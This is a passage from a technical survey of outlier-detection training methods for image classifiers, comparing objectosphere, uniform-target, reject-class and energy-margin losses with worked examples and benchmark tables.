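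The penalty should make more difference in networks with more features. Making ten logits equal imposes nine linear conditions on F. In the two-dimensional feature space of LeNet++, normally only the zero vector satisfies them all. A network with 1,024 features has at least 1,015 dimensions in which F can grow without changing the uniform prediction.

The absence of bias terms also matters. With biases of (1, 0, 0), a zero feature vector gives a confidence of 0.58 in the first class, so the two parts of the outlier loss are minimized by different vectors.

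### Choosing ξ and using length in the score

The parameter ξ sets a margin between ID inputs and outliers, but it also changes the scale of the features. Vareto, Linghu and colleagues (2023) explain in *Open-Set Face Recognition with Maximal Entropy and Objectosphere Loss* that a larger ξ lengthens all feature vectors, including those of unknown inputs, and that smaller final-layer weights can compensate. A larger gap in length therefore does not always mean better separation.

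The digit experiment of Dhamija and colleagues illustrates this. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of feature length and the mean prediction entropy. With ten classes, the highest possible entropy is 2.30.

| Training | Length, digits | Length, Devanagari | Entropy, digits | Entropy, Devanagari |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 94.9 ± 27.5 | 32.3 ± 18.5 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Uniform-target | 50.1 ± 17.4 | 1.5 ± 2.5 | 0.05 | 1.98 |
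| Objectosphere | 76.8 ± 28.6 | 2.2 ± 4.7 | 0.06 | 2.03 |

The objectosphere loss produced the largest gap in average length, 74.6 compared with 48.6 for the uniform-target loss. But it also made the digits' lengths vary more, so its gap was only 2.6 standard deviations of digit length, compared with 2.8 for the uniform-target loss. In this two-feature network, the uniform-target loss alone produced nearly all the separation.

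The trained difference in length can also contribute to the test-time score. Dhamija and colleagues multiply the softmax probability by the feature length:

s(x) = max_k p_k · ||F||

If an ID image and an outlier both have an MSP of 0.94 but lengths of 10 and 5, MSP alone cannot separate them. Multiplying MSP by length gives scores of 9.4 and 4.7, which can. The product is not a probability and has no upper limit, so a suitable threshold depends on the scale that ξ sets.

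### The 2018 experiments

In the first experiments, the LeNet++ network learned to classify the ten MNIST digits, with handwritten Latin letters as the auxiliary outliers. The test outliers were Devanagari characters, NotMNIST (letters in computer fonts) and CIFAR-10 photographs. The table gives the correct classification rate (CCR) at four false positive rates.

| Test outliers | Training | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
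|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devanagari | Plain softmax | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7.8% | 90.1% |
| | Reject class | 0.0% | 44.0% | 75.3% | 93.1% |
| | Uniform-target | 71.4% | 87.5% | 95.8% | 97.9% |
| | Objectosphere | 73.5% | 91.1% | 96.6% | 97.9% |
| NotMNIST | Plain softmax | 0.0% | 34.0% | 49.5% | 82.9% |
| | Reject class | 38.1% | 71.8% | 90.7% | 96.2% |
| | Uniform-target | 42.0% | 85.8% | 95.2% | 97.8% |
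| | Objectosphere | 51.2% | 89.7% | 95.6% | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Plain softmax | 76.8% | 86.2% | 92.9% | 96.4% |
| | Reject class | 82.3% | 95.5% | 97.3% | 97.3% |
| | Uniform-target | 97.3% | 97.9% | 98.0% | 98.1% |
| | Objectosphere | 96.6% | 97.4% | 97.9% | 97.9% |

The uniform-target loss clearly beat both plain softmax and the reject class on all three test sets. Adding the length penalty helped most on characters at low false positive rates but slightly reduced the CCR on photographs. The first column depends on very few images, because 0.01% of the 10,032 Devanagari characters is a single character. Dhamija and colleagues note that with some random initializations the uniform-target loss matched or beat the objectosphere loss.

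Dhamija and colleagues attribute the reject class's weaker result to the shape of the feature space. A reject class requires all outliers to lie in one region, even if they resemble different digits. Many Devanagari characters fell outside that region and overlapped with the digits. The objectosphere loss allows an outlier to point in the same direction as a digit as long as its vector is short.

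The second set used ResNet-18, a larger network with 1,024 features, to classify CIFAR-10. Half of CIFAR-100's broad categories were the auxiliary outliers, and the other half, along with SVHN, were the test outliers.

| Test outliers | Training | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Plain softmax | 19.2% | 29.5% | 46.0% | 64.7% |
| | Reject class | 20.1% | 30.2% | 48.0% | 69.8% |
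| | Uniform-target | 10.7% | 23.4% | 42.8% | 62.1% |
| | Objectosphere | 18.6% | 33.9% | 50.7% | 68.9% |
| | Objectosphere, scaled score | 25.5% | 39.0% | 54.5% | 70.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Plain softmax | – | 7.1% | 23.4% | 51.4% |
| | Reject class | – | 16.0% | 34.3% | 60.5% |
| | Uniform-target | – | 17.8% | 35.0% | 58.6% |
| | Objectosphere | – | 18.7% | 36.0% | 63.5% |
| | Objectosphere, scaled score | – | 25.8% | 43.3% | 66.5% |

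The CIFAR-100 test set has only 4,500 images, too few to measure a rate of 0.01%.

On SVHN, the uniform-target loss did worse than plain softmax at every rate. Adding the length penalty raised the CCR above plain softmax at three of the four rates and recovered most of the shortfall at the fourth. This fits the dimensional argument, since a network with 1,024 features can satisfy the uniform-target loss with long, fragile vectors. It doesn't prove the argument, because the experiment did not measure the length of the outliers' vectors.

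The scaled score gave the best result in every column, but Dhamija and colleagues report it only for the objectosphere network. Multiplying by length might also help an ordinary network, which may give outliers shorter vectors too. Van den Bergh and colleagues provide some evidence for this. Replacing MSP with the largest logit, which grows with feature length, raised the plain network's CCR at a 1% false positive rate from 53.4% to 64.1% in the easiest of their ImageNet tests but lowered it from 21.4% to 14.6% in the hardest.

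### Tests at ImageNet scale

The digit and CIFAR datasets have small images and few known classes. *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* (Palechor, Bhoumik and Günther, 2022) introduced three harder tests built from the 1,000 classes of the standard ImageNet set.

| Protocol | Known classes | Auxiliary outliers | Test outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 116 dog breeds | 67 other four-legged animals | 166 non-animal classes |
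| P2 | 30 hunting dogs | 31 other hunting dogs | 55 other four-legged animals |
| P3 | 151 mixed classes | 97 classes from the same groups | 164 classes from the same groups |

The comparison covered plain softmax, a reject class and the uniform-target loss, but not the objectosphere loss. After 120 passes over the P1 training data, the uniform-target loss had a correct classification rate (CCR) of 40.9% at a false positive rate of 1%, against 32.6% for plain softmax. When the stopping point was instead chosen by a confidence measure on validation data, the uniform-target loss had a CCR of 53.5% and plain softmax 54.3%. The advantage of the uniform-target loss at this false positive rate therefore depended on when training stopped, although it stayed ahead at a rate of 10%.

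The follow-up, *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, compared results on test images from the outlier classes used in training with results on images from new classes. On P3, at a false positive rate of 10%, the uniform-target loss raised the CCR from 43.3% to 65.6% for the outlier classes used in training, but only from 54.0% to 56.8% for the new ones. Most of the improvement did not transfer to the new classes, even though they came from the same broad groups.

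Van den Bergh and colleagues later ran the objectosphere loss itself on these protocols. The table gives the CCR at false positive rates of 1% and 10%, with MSP as the score.

| Training | P1, 1% | P1, 10% | P2, 1% | P2, 10% | P3, 1% | P3, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 53.4% | 71.8% | 21.8% | 50.5% | 21.4% | 64.9% |
| Reject class | 62.2% | 77.4% | 25.8% | 55.8% | 24.5% | 65.6% |
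| Uniform-target | 62.7% | 77.6% | 20.9% | 54.8% | 21.8% | 66.9% |
| Objectosphere | 64.9% | 77.8% | 25.1% | 56.5% | 26.6% | 67.4% |

The objectosphere loss came first in five of the six columns. As with SVHN, it helped most where the uniform-target loss helped little or not at all, at the 1% rate on P2 and P3. The differences at 10% are small, and the ImageNet results include no measure of variation between runs. On P3, the objectosphere loss had slightly lower accuracy without abstention than plain softmax, 84.9% against 85.7%.

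The comparison changes with other scores. PostMax divides the largest logit by the feature length plus one, then converts the result to a probability. On P3 at the 10% rate, CCR with PostMax was 60.6% after objectosphere training and 69.1% with a reject class. Dividing by length works against a loss that makes ID vectors long, but Van den Bergh and colleagues report that multiplying by length did not remove the harm. With GHOST, which compares features with typical values for each class, the two training methods were almost level, at 68.5% and 68.8%.

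Van den Bergh and colleagues attribute the poor combinations to "magnitude collapse", in which the penalty that shortens an outlier's vector also shortens the vectors of a known class it closely resembles. They reproduced the effect with handwritten digits as the known classes and the letters a to m as outliers, where the digit 1 looks like the letters i and l. Depending on the score, the objectosphere network accepted and correctly labeled between 58.1% and 88.7% of the 1s at that score's operating threshold, compared with at least 97.7% of the digits other than 1 and 9. With plain softmax, the range for the 1s was 94.1% to 97.6%.

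However, the reject class, which has no length penalty, also fell as low as 67.0% on the digit 1. Any classifier that learns to reject the letter l will probably reject some 1s. The length penalty may make this worse, but some of the drop comes from using outliers that are nearly indistinguishable from a known class.

### The cost of two more settings

The objectosphere loss needs values for λ and ξ, whereas a reject class can be trained without them. Dhamija and colleagues suggest choosing both by cross-class validation, in which the model is trained with half of the outlier classes and tested on the other half. This avoids tuning on the final test outliers but adds training runs.

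Van den Bergh and colleagues searched three values each of λ and ξ, or nine combinations. The best λ was 0.001 on all three ImageNet protocols, but the best ξ was 30 on P1, 20 on P2 and 10 on P3. Since 10 and 30 were the ends of the range for ξ, better values may lie outside it. The search also gave the objectosphere loss an advantage over the reject class and the uniform-target loss, which ran with fixed settings.

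On small images, the objectosphere loss improved little on the reject class and the uniform-target loss. With four CIFAR-10 classes as the known classes and 50 CIFAR-100 classes as auxiliary outliers, the CCR at a 1% false positive rate was 54.2% for plain softmax, 83.8% for the reject class, 83.5% for the uniform-target loss and 85.1% for the objectosphere loss. The last three differ by less than their standard deviations across five trials.

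### Applications

Researchers have also used the loss to shape features for systems that do not threshold softmax scores. Vareto and colleagues trained a small network on top of existing face-recognition models, using faces of people outside a watchlist as outliers. They compared faces by the angle between feature vectors, ignoring length, because scores that used length had problems they did not resolve. *Fast and Automatic Object Registration for Human-Robot Collaboration in Industrial Manufacturing* (2022) combined the loss with another that pulls each object's features toward the average for its class.

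A study of Raman spectroscopy, which identifies a substance from the way it scatters laser light, reported a much larger benefit. In *Raman spectroscopy in open world learning settings using the Objectosphere approach*, Balytskyi, Bendesky and colleagues (2021) trained a network to recognize 20 amino acids, using ten other chemicals as auxiliary outliers and ten more for testing. With plain softmax and a threshold of 0.99, the network accepted 10.0% of the spectra from the unseen chemicals and rejected 7.0% of the amino-acid spectra. With thresholds set so that no spectra from the unseen chemicals were accepted, the uniform-target network rejected 2.37% of the amino-acid spectra and the objectosphere network rejected 0.26%.

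These figures probably overstate the benefit in practice. Balytskyi and colleagues chose λ and ξ to minimize the rejection of amino acids, the same quantity they report as the improvement. They also measured pure crystalline samples and divided the resulting spectra between training and testing, so the test did not include the mixtures and impurities of clinical samples. A working laboratory could not confirm that a threshold accepts no unseen chemicals, because it would not have spectra of those chemicals.

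## An extra reject class

The uniform-target and objectosphere losses leave the classifier with its K known classes, so an outlier can only show up as low confidence or a short feature vector. A reject class adds one more output, number K+1, and training treats it as the correct label for every auxiliary outlier. The softmax then runs over K+1 logits, and ordinary cross-entropy applies to both kinds of input. With r as the reject logit, the loss is

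ID input of class y: −log p_y

outlier: L_reject = −log p_{K+1} = log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K) + exp(r)) − r

Suppose the outlier with logits (4, 1, 0) has a reject logit of 0. The four exponentials sum to 59.3, so the reject probability is 1/59.3, or 0.017, and the loss is 4.08.

The gradient is p_k for each known logit and p_{K+1} − 1 for the reject logit, which gives (0.92, 0.05, 0.02, −0.98) in the example. A step of size 1 against this gradient lowers all three known logits, the largest one most, and raises the reject logit to 0.98. The reject probability rises from 0.017 to 0.095. The uniform-target loss would have raised the two smaller logits, because it is lowest when the known classes have equal probability.

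A reject class doesn't require an outlier's known-class logits to be equal. An outlier with known-class logits of 10, 1 and 0 and a reject logit of 20 has a loss of only 0.00005, although class 1 is still far ahead of the other known classes. Wan and colleagues' objection that a uniform target erases an outlier's likeness to a class therefore doesn't apply to a reject class.

### A logistic loss on energy

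The probability that the network does not reject an input depends on the known logits only through the energy, E = −log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)):

P(not rejected) = exp(−E) / (exp(−E) + exp(r)) = σ(−E − r)

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)) is the logistic function. In the example, E is −4.07 and r is 0, so the probability is σ(4.07) = 0.983.

The loss splits in the same way. For an outlier, it equals log(1 + exp(−E − r)). For an ID input, it is the ordinary K-class cross-entropy plus log(1 + exp(E + r)). If the logits (4, 1, 0) belonged to an ID image of class 1, these two parts would be 0.066 and 0.017. Training with a fixed reject logit is therefore ordinary classification plus a logistic regression that separates ID inputs from outliers by their energy.

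According to Dhamija and colleagues, *Handwritten character recognition using neural network architectures* (Matan, Kiang and colleagues, 1990) used a fixed reject logit α by adding a constant exp(α) to the softmax denominator. The constant acts as an extra "none of the above" output node that training never updates. With it, confidence depends on the values of the logits as well as the differences between them. The logits (4, 1, 0) and (−2, −5, −6) have the same differences, so plain softmax gives both a confidence of 0.936. With α = 0, the confidence is 0.920 for the first set and 0.118 for the second. Even without outliers, the extra node penalizes a network that gives ID inputs low logits.

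Dhamija and colleagues describe the reject class as an extension of this method in which the network learns a value of α for each input. A network with a fixed node can represent the same predictions as one with a trained reject output. Subtracting the reject logit r from all K+1 logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, sets the reject logit to 0 and turns each known logit z_k into z_k − r. The final layer can compute these differences directly because they are linear in the feature vector. Gradient descent may still lead the two networks to different predictions.

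### Two scores from one network

The simplest way to use the trained network is to abstain whenever the reject class has the highest probability. In the running example, the network would accept the outlier as class 1. A threshold on a score allows finer control, and Bitterwolf and colleagues distinguish two natural scores:

s_1 = 1 − p_{K+1}

s_2 = the largest of p_1, …, p_K

The score s_1 is the probability that the network does not reject the input, and s_2 is s_1 multiplied by the MSP among the known classes alone. For the running outlier, s_1 is 0.983 and s_2 is 0.983 × 0.936 = 0.920.

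The two scores can diverge for ambiguous inputs. Suppose two inputs both have a reject probability of 0.05, but the first has known-class probabilities of (0.90, 0.03, 0.02) and the second has (0.40, 0.35, 0.20). Both have an s_1 of 0.95, but s_2 is 0.90 for the first and 0.40 for the second. An input has a high s_2 only if its reject probability is low and one known class has a high probability.

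Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend s_2 as the safest option when nothing is known about the outliers the classifier will encounter. The reject probability reflects the outliers used in training and may be uninformative about very different ones, but s_2 also uses the classifier's own uncertainty.

### Can one output cover every kind of outlier?

Dhamija and colleagues object that a reject class forces all outliers into one region of feature space, and the formula for the loss supports this. The network rejects an input when the sum of exp(z_k − r) over the known classes is small enough. That sum is a convex function of the feature vector, so the rejected region is convex. If the network rejects two feature vectors at a given threshold on s_1, it also rejects every vector on the line between them.

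For example, a network might have a single feature whose value is near 0 for ID images, near −5 for one kind of outlier and near 5 for another. Any threshold on s_1 that rejects both kinds of outlier also rejects the ID images.

With several reject outputs, the rejected region no longer has to be convex if the score sums their probabilities. The logits r_1 to r_M then act like a single reject logit equal to log(exp(r_1) + … + exp(r_M)). In the one-feature example, suppose the energy of the known classes is always −5 and two reject logits equal 2F and −2F, where F is the feature. The total reject probability is 0.013 at F = 0 and 0.993 at both −5 and 5. If the loss depends only on this total, two reject outputs with identical weights receive identical gradients, so any specialization has to come from random starting weights or from separate labels for different kinds of outlier.

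Short feature vectors are a second weak point. In a final layer without bias terms, a zero feature vector makes all K+1 logits equal. With ten known classes, each class then gets a probability of 1/11, so s_1 is 0.91 and a network that uses it would probably accept the input, while s_2 is only 0.09. Dhamija and colleagues saw this kind of failure in their digit network with a reject class, where most of the unfamiliar characters that overlapped with digits had feature vectors near zero.

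These restrictions apply to the features, and the earlier layers of a deep network may be able to map very different images into one region. The early evidence on whether they do was mostly unfavorable. Hendrycks and colleagues found that outlier training improved classifiers with a reject class but that these remained less competitive than ordinary multiclass ones, though the paper gave no figures. Lee's group, using outliers from their GAN, also got worse results with a reject class than with uniform targets. In the 2018 tests by Dhamija's group, the reject class did worse than the uniform-target loss on digits but better when a classifier trained on photographs was tested on house numbers.

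### Inputs far from the training data

The case for a reject class began with a criticism of uniform targets. In *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) argue that training a classifier to have low confidence on outliers close to the ID data usually doesn't give it low confidence on everything farther away. That was the hope behind training on such outliers, which Lee's GAN was meant to produce.

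Their argument concerns networks with ReLU activations, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Such a network divides its input space into regions and is linear within each one. An input that moves away from the origin in a straight line eventually enters a region that extends to infinity. From then on, each logit changes at a constant rate, and the gap between the logit with the highest rate and the others grows without limit. As Hein and colleagues had proved, the confidence then approaches 1 unless two or more classes tie for the highest rate.

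Suppose three logits are equal at the edge of the training data and rise by 0.2, 0.1 and 0 per unit of distance. The confidence is 1/3 at the edge, 0.67 after 10 units and 0.99 after 50. The uniform-target loss is at its minimum on outliers at the edge but does not affect these rates farther out. A network with a reject class also becomes very confident far from the data, but if the reject logit rises fastest, the high confidence is in the reject class.

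Vernekar and colleagues compared uniform targets with a reject class on points in a plane. Two known classes formed round clusters centered at (−10, 0) and (10, 0), and any point more than three standard deviations from both centers was an outlier. The test outliers filled a square 100 units wide. When the training outliers lay close around the clusters, a network trained with uniform targets assigned high confidence to many distant points, while a network with a reject class rejected them. When the training outliers filled the whole square, both methods worked and neither was clearly better.

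The argument is weaker for photographs. Pixel values have fixed limits, so no image lies arbitrarily far away, and a large collection of real outliers isn't confined to the edge of the ID data. Vernekar and colleagues acknowledge both points. They also don't guarantee that training will make the reject logit rise fastest in every direction. Whether it does depends on how completely the training outliers surround the known classes, which may be why the reject class did badly with Lee's GAN images. In the toy experiments, a GAN produced outliers near the data but left much of the edge uncovered.

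The group then built a better generator in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (2019), using a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images to a few numbers and reconstructs them. Most realistic images lie near a low-dimensional surface in the space of all possible pixel values, and the autoencoder approximates that surface. The group made one set of outliers by moving ID images off the surface in perpendicular directions, and the other by decoding points on the surface at the edge of the region that holds 95% of the training data.

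A network trained with these outliers and a reject class had a much lower FPR95 than Lee's method. With Fashion-MNIST, a set of small gray images of clothing, as the known classes and handwritten digits as the test outliers, FPR95 was 4.1%, against 87.4% for Lee's method. With handwritten digits as the known classes and letters as the test outliers, it was 1.6% against 31.0%. Classification accuracy fell from 91.9% to 91.2% on clothing and from 99.0% to 98.9% on digits.

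In one of the harder tests, with the digits 0 to 4 as the known classes and 5 to 9 as the outliers, the new method had a higher FPR95 (23.0%) than both Lee's method (21.9%) and an ordinary classifier with MSP (18.2%). The comparison changes both the outliers and the loss, so it cannot show how much the reject class contributed. The paper reports whichever of s_1 and s_2 gave better results, which was s_1 in every test except those with the digits 0 to 4.

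### A reject class with real outliers

Thulasidasan, Thapa and colleagues (2021) set out to show in *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* that a reject class works well with real outliers. They gave the label K+1 to 100,000 unlabeled images from 80 Million Tiny Images and trained with ordinary cross-entropy, which has no weight λ to tune. They used the predicted probability of the reject class as the outlier score.

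The table compares their results with the published Outlier Exposure figures for the same architecture. The numbers are false-alarm rates, using the version of FPR95 that measures the share of ID images wrongly flagged as outliers.

| Test outliers | CIFAR-10, uniform-target | CIFAR-10, reject class | CIFAR-100, uniform-target | CIFAR-100, reject class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 4.8% | 2.0% | 42.9% | 40.5% |
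| LSUN | 12.1% | 0.1% | 57.5% | 9.3% |
| Places365 | 17.3% | 0.2% | 49.8% | 23.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.7% | 0.1% | 12.1% | 13.3% |

The reject class did much better on the two sets of scene photographs. On CIFAR-100, its results for SVHN and noise varied too much over five runs to show which method was better, with standard deviations of 12 and 15 percentage points.

The results on text were more mixed. For the classifier of newsgroup posts, AUROC was higher than with Outlier Exposure on all five test sets. For a classifier that labels movie reviews as positive or negative, it rose from 85.9% to 99.4% when the test outliers were reviews from another collection, but fell from 88.3% to 70.7% when they were descriptions of images. The large fall is consistent with the concern that one reject output covers some kinds of outlier and misses others, though the paper doesn't investigate the cause.

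The image comparison has a serious weakness. Thulasidasan and colleagues copied the Outlier Exposure results from Hendrycks and colleagues, whose main experiments only fine-tuned an already trained classifier. Hendrycks and colleagues noted that training with outliers from the start can do better. The two methods also used different scores. When Bitterwolf and colleagues trained classifiers with both losses in the same way, the two losses performed about equally well.

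Thulasidasan and colleagues also compared the reject class with methods designed to improve a network's uncertainty estimates. For a CIFAR-100 classifier tested on SVHN, AUROC was 87.7% with the reject class, 82.4% with an ensemble of five networks and 78.5% with plain MSP. Only the reject-class network had trained on outliers, so the comparison mainly shows the value of training on them. The paper does refute the view that reject classes are ineffective, but it reports no ID accuracy or calibration results, so it doesn't show whether a reject class makes either worse.

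### Choosing difficult outliers

A network with a reject class can also rank its training outliers by how easily it recognizes them. In *ATOM*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) used this ranking to concentrate training on difficult outliers. Before each pass over the data, they drew 400,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images and sorted them by reject probability, from lowest to highest. They then skipped a fixed fraction at the start of the list and trained on the next 100,000.

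Chen and colleagues skipped one eighth of the outliers for CIFAR-10 and one half for CIFAR-100, fractions they chose using held-out images from the same collection. Skipping three quarters left only easy outliers and made detection worse.

The method also trains against adversarial attacks. In half of each batch, it makes the outliers as hard as possible to reject, using changes too small to alter what they show. At test time, the score is the reject probability.

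On unaltered test outliers, ATOM had an average FPR95 of 1.7% with a CIFAR-10 classifier, compared with 3.7% for Outlier Exposure. On CIFAR-100, ATOM had 32.3% and Outlier Exposure 49.2%. When the test outliers were altered to evade detection, Outlier Exposure accepted nearly all of them on both datasets, while ATOM accepted 20.6% on CIFAR-10 and 38.7% on CIFAR-100.

Most of this robustness came from the choice of outliers and the training against attacks. On altered outliers with CIFAR-10, FPR95 was about 24 percentage points higher when Chen and colleagues picked the outliers at random, and about 79 points higher when they left the attacks out of training. They did not try the same procedure with uniform targets, although that version could have ranked outliers by MSP instead. ATOM shows that a reject class works with these techniques, but not that it suits them better than uniform targets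 do.

### Unbalanced classes

When some classes are much more common than others, a reject class avoids having to choose a target distribution over them, because every outlier is labelled K+1. Miao and colleagues tested whether this helps on long-tailed versions of three datasets, marked LT below. They also developed a corrected version of the reject-class method, called calibrated outlier class learning. FPR95 is the share of outliers accepted.

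| Dataset | Training | FPR95 | AUROC | ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-LT | Uniform-target | 53.2% | 89.8% | 73.6% |
| | Reject class | 41.1% | 89.9% | 74.5% |
| | Calibrated | 30.9% | 93.3% | 81.6% |
| CIFAR-100-LT | Uniform-target | 86.3% | 73.5% | 39.4% |
| | Reject class | 81.9% | 73.6% | 41.5% |
| | Calibrated | 74.1% | 78.3% | 46.4% |
| ImageNet-LT | Uniform-target | 91.0% | 68.3% | 44.0% |
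| | Reject class | 77.5% | 68.7% | 44.8% |
| | Calibrated | 75.6% | 71.9% | 51.1% |

The plain reject class lowered FPR95 on all three datasets but barely changed AUROC. It therefore ranked inputs about as well overall, and the improvement came at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. That threshold depends on the ID images scored as least familiar, which in long-tailed data often belong to rare classes. On CIFAR-10-LT, FPR95 fell from 72.1% to 52.7% when all ID test images came from rare classes, but rose from 20.6% to 22.7% when they all came from common classes.

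A classifier with a plain reject class still confused rare classes with outliers, and outliers with common classes. Miao and colleagues added a training loss for each error. The first pulls the features of each rare-class image toward a learned representative of its class and away from outliers. The second draws outliers together and keeps them farther from common-class images than from one another, by at least a set margin.

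At test time, the third part of the method subtracts τ log n_i from the logit of each class i, where n_i is the class's share of the ID training data and τ sets the strength of the correction. The reject class gets n = 1, the combined share of all the known classes, so its logit doesn't change. With τ = 1, this is the same as dividing each class's probability by its n_i and rescaling the results to sum to one.

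Suppose the common class makes up 90% of the training data and the rare class 1%. Two inputs each have a reject probability of 0.30, with the remaining 0.70 on the common class for the first input and on the rare class for the second. The correction lowers the reject probability to 0.28 for the first input and 0.004 for the second. This suits long-tailed data if inputs that look like a common class are more likely to be outliers than inputs that look like a rare one.

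The correction was the most useful part for classification. Adding it alone to the plain reject class on CIFAR-10-LT raised accuracy on rare classes from 56.5% to 76.6% and lowered FPR95 from 41.1% to 34.4%. A standard adjustment for class frequency helped uniform targets much less than it helped the reject class. With the adjustment, FPR95 was 53.4% for uniform targets and 36.5% for the reject class.

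These results don't show that a reject class is the best starting point for every long-tailed problem. Without any correction for imbalance, the energy-margin loss had a lower FPR95 than the plain reject class on both CIFAR-10-LT (33.8%) and CIFAR-100-LT (76.3%). When CIFAR-10 images were the test outliers for CIFAR-100-LT, even the calibrated method accepted 93.9% of them.

### A separate output for ID versus outlier

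The reject class combines two tasks in one softmax, choosing a known class and separating ID inputs from outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues built a network that keeps the tasks apart. It also has K+1 outputs, but the softmax covers only the first K. The last output, d, passes through a logistic function by itself and gives the probability σ(d) that the input is ID. The loss is

ID input of class y: −log p_y − log σ(d)

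outlier: −log(1 − σ(d))

where p_y now comes from the K-class softmax. A weight on the outlier term sets the balance between ID inputs and outliers, and the usual value of 1 treats them as equally common.

This loss differs from the reject-class loss only in applying the logistic loss to a separate output instead of to −E − r, which depends on the known logits. For the outlier with logits (4, 1, 0), the gradient on the three known logits is (0.92, 0.05, 0.02) with a reject class and zero with a separate output. With a separate output, outliers can influence the known classes only by changing the features that both tasks share.

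Sharing those features improves detection. Bitterwolf and colleagues compared the shared network with two separate networks, one for each task, using a score that combined both outputs. Sharing lowered average FPR95 from 21.4% to 16.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 41.9% to 33.1% on CIFAR-100. Pairing the separately trained classifier with the shared network's ID-versus-outlier output gave nearly the same results, 16.0% and 33.4%, so sharing mainly improved the ID-versus-outlier output. Learning to tell the known classes apart probably gives that output better features than training on the outlier task alone would.

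A separate output can also learn from ID images that have no class labels, since training it only requires knowing that they are ID. A reject class and the uniform-target loss both need a class label for every ID image. When only 10% of the ID training images had labels, the shared network did better than Outlier Exposure.

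## Energy-margin losses

An energy-margin loss sets targets directly for the energy of the known logits and leaves the classifier with its K outputs. A reject class shapes that energy indirectly, through a softmax with one more output. Liu and colleagues proposed the loss in a 2020 paper that also proposed energy as a score for classifiers trained without outliers.

### Energy as a score

The energy of an input, E(x) = −log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)), is roughly the negative of the largest logit. It retains the logits' overall level, which softmax discards. Adding 6 to each of the logits (4, 1, 0) lowers the energy from −4.07 to −10.07 but leaves the maximum softmax probability (MSP) at 0.936.

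A simple identity connects the two scores:

log MSP = z_max + E(x)

where z_max is the largest logit. Familiar inputs tend to have a high z_max and a low energy, so the two terms partly cancel and MSP loses some of the evidence. Liu and colleagues give the example of a CIFAR-10 photograph and a house number that received almost the same MSP, 1.0 and 0.99, from a CIFAR-10 classifier. Their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

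Ordinary training tends to lower the energy of ID images even though the loss has no energy term. A small gradient step of size η on the logits changes the energy by about η(p_1² + … + p_K² − p_y). If the correct class y is already the most probable, the sum of squares cannot exceed p_y, so the energy falls or stays the same. The decrease is small when the classifier is confident in the correct class. For an image of class 1 with logits (4, 1, 0), the change is about −0.06η.

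Liu and colleagues also argue that energy tracks the probability density of the inputs, because a density defined from the logits satisfies −log p(x) = E(x) + log Z, where Z is the same for every input. But classification training doesn't make this density match the data, because adding the same amount to all of an input's logits changes its implied density without changing its classification loss.

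The practical case for the energy score is therefore empirical. Without outlier training, replacing MSP with energy lowered average FPR95 over six test sets from 51.0% to 33.0% for a CIFAR-10 classifier and from 80.4% to 73.6% for a CIFAR-100 classifier. But when the test outliers were textures, the CIFAR-10 classifier's AUROC fell from 88.5% to 85.2%.

### The two hinge terms

The energy-margin loss penalizes ID inputs whose energy is above a level m_in and outliers whose energy is below a higher level m_out:

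ID input: max(0, E(x) − m_in)²

outlier: max(0, m_out − E(x))²

Each term is a squared hinge, which is zero on one side of its margin and grows quadratically on the other. The training loss is the ordinary classification loss plus λ times the sum of the two terms.

Raising the logit z_k lowers the energy at a rate of p_k. For an outlier below the margin, the gradient is therefore

∂/∂z_k max(0, m_out − E)² = 2(m_out − E) p_k

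Gradient descent on the outlier penalty lowers each logit in proportion to its softmax probability. Take m_out = −5, λ = 0.1 and an outlier with logits (10, 7, 6). The penalty is 25.7 and its gradient is (9.49, 0.47, 0.17). With the penalty weighted by λ, a step of size 1 changes the logits to (9.05, 6.95, 5.98) and raises the energy from −10.07 to −9.21. The confidence also falls, from 0.936 to 0.855, because the largest logit drops the most.

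The reject-class loss also lowers all the known logits, but its gradients on them sum to at most 1 and never reach zero. The hinge's gradient grows with the outlier's distance from the margin and becomes zero once the outlier reaches it.

When an ID input's energy E is above the margin m_in, the gradient of the penalty with respect to logit k is −2(E − m_in) p_k, so gradient descent raises every logit and raises the most probable class's logit fastest. With m_in = −23, an ID image with logits (4, 1, 0) has a penalty of 358.5, although the classifier may already label it correctly with 94% confidence. The logits (23, 20, 19) give the same softmax probabilities but no penalty.

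Liu and colleagues used m_in = −23 and m_out = −5 for CIFAR-10, and −27 and −5 for CIFAR-100. Their appendix gives these values correctly, but the main text swaps the two labels, listing −3, −5 and −7 as candidates for m_in and −15 to −27 for m_out. With m_in = −5 and m_out = −23, the loss would not penalize ID images or outliers with energies between those values, so it would not push their energies apart.

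### Reading the right score

An outlier can satisfy an energy-margin loss even if the classifier labels it with high confidence. The table shows three outliers with identical softmax probabilities, at m_out = −5.

| Logits | MSP | Energy | Outlier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 0) | 0.936 | −4.07 | 0 |
| (10, 7, 6) | 0.936 | −10.07 | 25.7 |
| (14, 11, 10) | 0.936 | −14.07 | 82.2 |

The first outlier is already above the margin, so the loss doesn't penalize it. A network can remove the penalty on the other two by lowering all their logits equally, which doesn't change their MSP. A detector trained with this loss but thresholded on MSP might therefore accept all three.

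Uniform-target training can likewise fail with an energy-based detector, because equal logits of any value minimize the uniform-target loss. An outlier can therefore minimize the loss and still have an energy low enough for the detector to classify it as in-distribution. The test-time score has to be one that the training loss controls. This means energy after energy-margin training, and MSP or the cross-entropy to uniform after uniform-target training.

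### One margin or two

The loss could instead have used a single margin m on the difference between an ID input and an outlier:

max(0, E(x_in) − E(x_out) + m)

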